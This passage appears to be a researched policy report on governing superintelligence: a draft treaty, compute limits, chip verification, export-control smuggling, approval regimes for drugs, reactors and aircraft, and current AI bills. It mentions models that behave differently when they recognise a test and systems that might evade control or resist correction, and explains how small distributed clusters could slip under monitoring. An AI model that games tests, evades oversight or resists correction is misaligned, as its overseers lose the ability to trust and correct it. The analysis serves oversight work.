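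A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. As drafted, the treaty would let either country veto an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. This is a serious flaw, because the treaty's main purpose is to reassure these two countries about each other.

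Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could sabotage a project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bomb its chips, even in a country that had never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or destroy its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal would be hard to prevent in practice. One option they mention is for American and Chinese officials to install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

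### How much the 16-chip limit allows

Sixteen chips, which is just inside the limit, at 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each would together perform 8 × 10¹⁵. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes necessary, in about two weeks, and 10²⁴ in about four years. Scher and colleagues get one week and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. On either estimate, a small secret cluster could easily do training that needs approval, but it would be too slow for most prohibited runs.

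Distributed training could greatly reduce that delay. In its simplest form, each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites then combine their changes. Older methods combine changes after every small step, which requires very fast connections, but newer ones let each site train alone for longer. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could in principle finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in two weeks. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $50 million, which a company could afford and a state could afford easily.

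Better algorithms also shorten the time. This table shows how long it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, assuming communication between the sites causes no delay.

| Algorithms | 16 chips | 10 sites of 16 | 100 sites of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
| After two years, improving 3 times a year | 161 days | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| After two years, improving 10 times a year | 14 days | 1.4 days | 3.5 hours |

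Real sites would lose some time, but not enough to restore a margin of years. The treaty would ban linking small clusters like this, but enforcing the ban would depend on someone noticing.

To make distributed training harder, the draft also limits each unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes for each parameter, so a site could hold a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. That would prevent the simplest form of distributed training from producing the largest models, but it would still allow a model with 70 billion parameters. Barnett suggests lowering the memory limit or the chip limit, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites. But lower limits would mean monitoring more ordinary businesses, and a competent state might disguise its traffic.

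The margin therefore depends heavily on the restrictions on research. Progress also comes in jumps, which could leave inspectors no time to adjust the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2. Another invention like that would reduce the four years to about 200 days.

### Which methods of verification are ready

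Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assuming that a cheating government would be skilled and well funded. They found that most of the technical methods need years of development, but inspectors with enough physical access can often do the same job. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, compiled 28 ways to support a ban on research, from whistleblower rewards to automated review of code.

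| What inspectors need to know | Usable now | Needs development | Hard against a determined state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Site visits, cameras, sales records | Chips that report their own location | Small secret sites |
| What known chips are doing | Switching them off under supervision | Checking records by repeating the work; secure add-on processors | Disguised training |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying, signed declarations | AI review of code and of how people use models | Small experiments; AI research on hidden chips |

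A chip could report its location by answering timed messages. A server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracted it from the chip could put it in another device and answer from there.

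Knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could record all its work and show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. The records would have to be nearly complete. At the rate used above, 10,000 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would use only 0.6 per cent of that capacity, or 0.06 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips.

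Inspectors could test the records by repeating a sample of the recorded work. If an operator had falsified 100 entries and the inspectors checked a random 3 per cent of all entries, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry. But they would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the data or fake the result, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The method also can't detect work on chips that don't appear in the records.

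A more promising device is a secure processor beside each AI chip that checks what the chip is doing and destroys itself if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and still expected good ones to take two to five years. Limits on connections between chips are closer to ready because they need only small changes to existing equipment.

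Research is harder to check than training because it leaves fewer physical traces. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects, and both are available now. An American programme that rewards people for reporting financial crimes has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and a treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. Scher also lists lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not established that they work for screening. At companies that agree to monitoring, AI systems could read all the code and report only suspected violations, but inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tricked these systems or hidden code from them.

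Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is uncertain overall how well states could verify a research ban. Scher worked on the draft treaty and both studies, so the treaty and studies don't independently confirm each other. But Scher and colleagues want the treaty to work, which makes their doubts about it more convincing.

### The record of export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, though they are much weaker than the rules in the draft treaty.

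Extrapolating from known cases, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI later added up the smuggling allegations for 2024 and 2025 and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Some of the allegations may be false, and other cases may never have been discovered. Epoch AI also used parts of the CNAS work in a separate estimate, so the two sources overlap.

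In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is suspicious.

The case of Megaspeed shows how hard it is to check chips after the sale. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000, more than a third of the total. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they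 did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia says it has since found substantially all of the chips by visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Sometimes a simple check might have raised the alarm. A little-known firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling in the case. According to Grunewald, the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

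Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written statement for the hearing, he described new technology for detecting smuggled chips but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

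Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips abroad, which is generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and projects that it will nearly triple by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it rents abroad. On these figures, rented chips and the 300,000 allegedly smuggled ones make up about 46 per cent of the total. The estimates' dates don't quite match, but the result fits Grunewald's estimate of almost half.

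The controls have still had an effect. Somala and Bye think the controls limit Huawei's most important ways of expanding, and the site Cottier and Bye studied will probably remain far behind its American rival until at least 2028. Even leaky controls can be worthwhile for a government that wants to keep a lead over China.

A treaty against superintelligence would have to miss far fewer chips than an export control, because a loss that hardly matters to an export control could defeat a ban. Suppose inspectors recovered 99 per cent of the 300,000 chips in the smuggling allegations. If someone gathered the remaining 3,000 in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days.

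But export controls are in some ways harder to enforce than the draft treaty would be. The Chinese government has no reason to help enforce them, sellers earn money on every chip that gets through, and nobody outside the companies keeps a full register of where the chips go. Under the treaty, China would police its own territory, and every member would update a list of its clusters and their chips every 90 days. Renting chips abroad would no longer get around the rules, because those chips would be in monitored sites. The record of export controls is therefore fairly strong evidence against relying on sellers and occasional audits, but weaker evidence about a system that registers each chip at the factory, which nobody has tried.

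The American government would also have to decide what it wants from the controls. It has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China since December 2025, although Grunewald estimates only about 40,000 have arrived. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. Companies have less reason to pay for careful tracking if the rule behind it may disappear in the next trade deal.

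### Intrusion, secrets and small experiments

For most people, the treaty would be less intrusive than it sounds. Few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and a few old games consoles would be far below the limit. The treaty would mainly burden companies and researchers. Officials could question scientists about their work, follow their careers and install monitoring software on their computers. Scher admits that bad governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. That is a reasonable answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade people who think the surveillance would address a threat that doesn't exist.

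Companies and governments would also worry about protecting their secrets. The draft would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training site, and inspectors on challenge inspections could pass on only information relevant to the treaty. But the technical body would have to share everything it received with the United States and China, so American officials could learn a Chinese company's training methods, and vice versa. Automated checks that report only violations would help, but they need more work.

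Military sites are even harder to verify, because a state may refuse to let a rival's inspectors near them. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access there, although Scher and colleagues recognise that other members might find this unfair. The reduced access would also make these sites an obvious place to hide a forbidden project. Barnett notes that even an honest government still has to prove that its closed bases contain no secret cluster.

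Because of these difficulties, a government might prefer to destroy all AI chips and close the factories. A country that broke the treaty would then need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to react. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring instead because it would let people keep the benefits of existing models. They accept that a country might be able to move quickly if it seized its own monitored chips.

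None of this would catch research that needs only a few chips. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the new techniques in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of them using less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is half the treaty's limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

However, many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. If all the big clusters are monitored, inspectors can look there for unfamiliar methods. A ban would also discourage most people from attempting frontier research. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

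These answers assume that human experts still do most of the research. A secret project would then have to recruit from a fairly small group of people, and others might notice their absence or one of them might talk. If AI models could do the work, the project would need only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore wants governments to stop companies from developing such models. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But no test can yet establish the most a model can do, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe to release.

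## Approval before building: drugs, reactors, aircraft and AI law

Inspectors who find a large cluster of chips still need to know whether its owner has permission to use it. Drug makers, reactor builders and aircraft manufacturers already need similar permission. The company applies to an agency, pays for the tests, hands over the results, and must show that its product is safe enough. The agency can ask for more evidence or refuse. The company may not go ahead until the agency approves, so an unanswered application has the same effect as a refusal.

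In most other businesses, a company may sell what it likes until someone shows that the product is harmful. An approval regime puts the burden of proof on the company. This matters most when the evidence is thin, because a product stays off the market if nobody can tell whether it is dangerous. The company also has to look for dangers it might prefer not to know about, since it can't sell the product without test results. The weakness is that the agency mostly sees evidence that the applicant produced. It therefore needs access to the raw data, and staff who notice when something is missing.

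### Drugs

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical, to make a sweet liquid medicine. The company tested the medicine's flavour but not its safety, and no law required safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the medicine an "elixir", which meant it should contain alcohol, and it contained none.

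Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

That default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. A company applied in 1960 to sell it as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the evidence incomplete, and each request for more restarted the review period. She was still requesting evidence in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly because the company had given doctors samples for supposed trials, which didn't require the FDA's permission.

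A 1962 law closed both gaps. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval, which required evidence that the drug was safe and controlled trials showing that it worked. The FDA also gained control over trials on people. Under today's rules, a company may start a trial, perhaps on a few dozen volunteers, 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency stops it, but may not sell the drug, which millions might take, until the agency approves it.

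The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the drawbacks of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Using the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs, Peltzman calculated that the number would have stayed near 40 without the law. He found little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market, and estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug spending.

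Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in both, but more so in the United States, which suggests the law caused part of the fall. Peltzman's finding about useless drugs has held up less well. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 ineffective.

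Regulators also have a personal reason to be slow. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, they take the blame when something they approve goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well, and no one holds them accountable for refusing something good. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can sue, but those who die for lack of a good one usually never learn that it could have existed.

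In the earlier worked example, a safe AI system brings 100 units of benefit and a dangerous one causes 1,000 units of harm. A regulator who weighed both fairly and had to decide once and for all would approve the system if the chance of danger was below about 9 per cent. A regulator who got all the blame for harm but credit for only a tenth of the benefit would refuse it if that chance was above about 1 per cent.

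This bias toward refusal can change. In the late 1980s AIDS patients, who knew which drugs they were waiting for, protested outside the FDA. The agency began to approve some drugs sooner, and in 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Review times roughly halved over the following years. AI companies would be just as visible as those patients and have far more money, so an AI regulator might face as much pressure to approve as to refuse.

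### Reactors

Nuclear licensing starts earlier than drug approval. For decades an American utility needed one permit to start building a reactor and another to run it. Regulators reviewed the design and the site before granting the first, then checked what the utility had built before granting the second. This is the nearest precedent for requiring approval before training a model and again before using it.

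The second decision can come after most of the money has been spent. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, but local officials decided that nobody could evacuate the area in an accident. The plant received its full operating licence in 1989 but never sold any power, because the utility had already agreed with the state to close it. Stopping the plant so late was expensive but still effective, because a reactor cannot be moved or copied.

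AI Impacts writes that safety oversight raised the cost of building American reactors tenfold. The size of the increase is about right. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that some plants begun in the late 1960s cost under $1,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while some still under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost around $10,000. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

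It is less certain how much of this was due to safety rules. Regulators changed requirements for half-built plants, so builders had to redo finished work. Delay alone is expensive. If a utility borrows at 10 per cent and spreads the same spending over ten years instead of five, the total bill with interest rises by about 30 per cent. But utilities also ordered custom designs and managed many projects badly, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. In South Korea, which also licenses reactors before construction, costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008, as builders repeated similar designs.

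The most recent large American project also suggests that licensing is only part of the problem. In 2012 the regulator approved construction and operation together for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, to avoid another Shoreham. The reactors still opened about seven years late, and their cost rose from roughly $14 billion to more than $30 billion. So AI Impacts is probably wrong to attribute the whole tenfold increase to oversight, although unpredictable oversight clearly did a lot of harm.

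Slow approval can also make a technology less safe. As AI Impacts notes, utilities that built fewer reactors and tried fewer small experiments learned less about how to build reactors cheaply and safely. If researchers learn about AI safety mainly by studying new models, a regulator who stopped all new models would likewise limit what they learn.

### Aircraft

Aviation shows that approval and progress can go together. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each airliner design before an airline can fly passengers in it. Between February 2009 and January 2025, manufacturers introduced several new airliners, and American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person.

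The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. This delegation failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down and relied on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA officials who had seen the earlier figure did not properly reassess the stronger version, and most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

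Engineers normally protect against such a fault by using independent parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the software acts only when two independent sensors agree, both would have to fail in the same hour for it to act wrongly, which should happen about once in 10 billion hours. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is once in a billion hours. Boeing had not rated an MCAS failure as potentially catastrophic, so it accepted one sensor.

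The first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. Soon afterwards, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a failure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, in March 2019, killed 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA was among the last regulators to do so.

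In this case the agency was too trusting, although the blame asymmetry predicts that it would be too cautious. It had worked with Boeing for decades and relied on its engineers, and grounding the aircraft would have hurt Boeing, one of the country's largest exporters. An AI agency would probably start out even more dependent on the companies it regulated, because they would employ most of the experts and own most of the computers needed for testing.

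The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

### Small steps and local harms

Drug makers, reactor operators and aircraft manufacturers can test in small, fairly safe steps and stop before the next one if something fails. A drug company starts with animals, then gives a low dose to a few dozen people, and only later tests hundreds or thousands of patients. Operators first run a reactor at low power, and pilots fly a new aircraft gently before taking it to its limits.

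Harm from drugs, reactors and aircraft also stays fairly local. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. The Chernobyl explosion spread contamination across much of Europe, but other countries could still respond and change their own reactors. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines had fewer than 400 of the planes and knew where each one was.

A frontier model meets the first condition only in part. A regulator could treat training computation like a drug dose and let each run use at most three times as much as the last. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP would then take five steps, or two and a half years if each included six months of study. But because of reinforcement learning, a small increase in computation might produce a large increase in capability.

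Tests give weaker evidence about a model than about a drug. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, a regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For a drug trial with 3,000 patients, that is one in 1,000. A model that completed 10,000 test tasks without serious misbehaviour could still misbehave in 3 out of every 10,000. At that rate, a billion tasks a day would produce 300,000 incidents. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model behaves the same in both. A drug's effect on a patient's liver doesn't depend on whether a regulator is watching, but some models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test.

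Engineers cannot estimate an AI model's safety from the failure rates of its parts, as they do with aircraft, because nobody knows those rates for the parts of a neural network. All copies of a model share the same flaws, so one copy is not an independent check on another.

Whether the harm stays local depends mostly on who has the weights. A company that hosts a faulty model can withdraw it in hours, much faster than airlines can ground a fleet, but it can't withdraw weights that have been published or stolen. AI Impacts adds that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, AI rules that worked as well as nuclear power rules have would still not be good enough.

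Approval before release suits a hosted model whose main danger is misuse by customers. It works much less well for a system that might escape or resist correction, because the agency would have to decide before training, with only plans and earlier models to examine. Nuclear engineers can judge a reactor from drawings because they understand the physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. Approval before training can still be useful, because an agency can refuse whatever it can't judge. But the refusal would rest on ignorance, and the applicant might have no way to prove the agency wrong.

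In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed the FAA as a model for now. He said that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and that he would consider tougher rules at that point.

### When AI laws apply

Some AI laws apply only after harm, when a victim sues or a company reports an incident. Others apply before a company releases a model, uses it internally, or trains it. The earlier a law applies, the less likely it has been to give anyone the power to refuse approval.

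Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or recall a model, but the developer doesn't need its permission to train or release one.

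California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely before training a very large model. It would also have barred them from releasing the model, or putting it to most internal uses, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it focused on the size of models instead of where people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

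Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The last duty is unusual because it covers models that no customer has seen. The state can only fine companies that break these rules, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model for being dangerous.

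New York followed a similar path with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and made the law similar to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026.

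President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests, but gave it no power to block those runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*).

China comes closest to drug-style approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer generative AI to the public must first pass a security assessment and register the service. In practice, officials test the model and can delay its release. But much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content. The rules also don't cover research or purely internal use, so a Chinese company could train a dangerous model and use it for AI research without this approval.

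The table also includes the American federal measures of 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Earliest stage it reaches | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training, by notice | The Commission, once the model is on the market |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Before training | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| California SB 53 | In force | Internal use, by report | Nobody |
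| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Before release | Nobody |
| Biden's 2023 order | Revoked in 2025 | Training, by report | Nobody |
| China's 2023 rules | In force | Before public release | Chinese regulators |
| Trump's June 2026 order | In force, voluntary | Before release | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Before release | Its licences cover auditors |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Before release | The government, with appeal to a court |
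| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Before release or use | A federal court |
| Amodei's November proposal | Outline only | Before training | The government |

### American proposals for a power to refuse

In early 2026 some of Trump's officials talked about an "FDA for AI", but the order he signed in June rejected the idea. It says that nothing in the order creates a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). Developers can instead choose to give the government early access (described in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

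Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration effectively blocked a model that was already out. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The department withdrew the requirement at the end of the month. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

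The American government can already restrict a model, but it has no process like the FDA's for doing so. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to. A drug company knows roughly which trials it has to run, but a developer under an improvised order may not know what evidence would satisfy the government. The public also can't tell whether the government acted because of safety or politics.

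The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in Congress in July, would require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The largest would also have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed a stronger bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block an unsafe release, though companies could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

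Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026).

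This nearly reverses the FDA's burden of proof. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous, and the court would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the auditors'. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would also prevent states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

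Anthropic's draft raises even stronger concerns about auditors' independence than those raised by Boeing's critics. Auditors could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they audited, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A licence like the one in the FRONTIER Act would help, because an auditor could lose it for careless work.

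Anthropic's caution is understandable after what happened in June. A court hearing protects a company from an official with a grudge. But it is very hard to prove that a disaster is imminent when the evidence is thin, and approval regimes exist for such cases. A better safeguard would be an agency with published standards, whose decisions a court could review for fairness without repeating the whole technical assessment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

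In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block deployment. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asked that it also be able to block internal use and training if they present "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted by Lifland). He wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company, which a voluntary White House accord also encourages. An agency would then see much more than the results a company chose to submit.

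He also changed his position on the role of the states. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they cause carelessly. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

Even this proposal falls short of an approval regime, because a company can go ahead unless the government blocks it, as companies could under the drug law of 1938. An overworked agency might miss a dangerous training run because it ran out of time. Congress could instead borrow the rule for drug trials and require developers to give 30 days' notice before a large run. Training would still start by default, but the agency would first have a chance to object. For a system that might be impossible to correct, it would be safer to follow the rule for selling drugs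 and forbid training until the agency approved it.

None of these proposals is law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal AI legislation as largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and many of them want to act. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto a new bill.

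### The lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the complaint relies on recent cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

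Nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to freeze frontier AI development before any harm occurs, though lawsuits usually come after harm. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private groups ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. It challenges practices including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). By 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

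To sue under this law, the groups, like any private plaintiff, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fight the practice. The groups would then have the much harder task of convincing a judge that developing a model is unlawful or unfair although no statute forbids it. The companies' warnings help show that the danger is foreseeable, but a company can still argue that it is managing the risk responsibly.

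If the groups won, the judge would have to define "new model" and decide when the companies could start again, with no technical staff to check whether they were complying. Congress could give an agency those powers and the staff to enforce them. A court order would also bind only the companies in the case, leaving their competitors in China free to continue.

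## What treaties on nuclear, biological and other weapons achieved

Congress can't bind a Chinese laboratory, so a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need an agreement between governments. Supporters of a ban often cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents, but those treaties have a mixed record.

| Agreement | When it came | How members check it | Known or alleged violators | What followed |
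|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | After the first atomic bombs, before a second country had one | International inspection and ownership of dangerous plants | Never adopted | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Before anyone put nuclear weapons in orbit | No inspections in orbit | None confirmed | The Soviet Union deployed a missile that flew part of an orbit |
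| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | After five countries had tested nuclear weapons | Inspectors account for nuclear material | Iraq, Libya, North Korea and others | Stronger inspections, but North Korea left and built bombs |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Before anyone put nuclear weapons on the seabed | Countries watch each other | None known | Nobody put them there |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | After several countries had built them | No inspections | Soviet Union | A secret Soviet programme ran for almost 20 years |
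| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | After wide use in war | Inspectors visit declared sites and factories | Syria, Russia | Countries destroyed their declared stockpiles, but attacks continued |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | After prototypes, before wide use | No inspections | None confirmed | Armies kept lasers that dazzle people or damage sensors |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer began as a report by a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the consultants thought inspections alone would fail. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would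 spread its plants among many countries, so no country would have much of a head start if the system collapsed. The report also made a serious technical mistake, common at the time, by assuming that the authority could supply power stations with "denatured" material that was useless for bombs.

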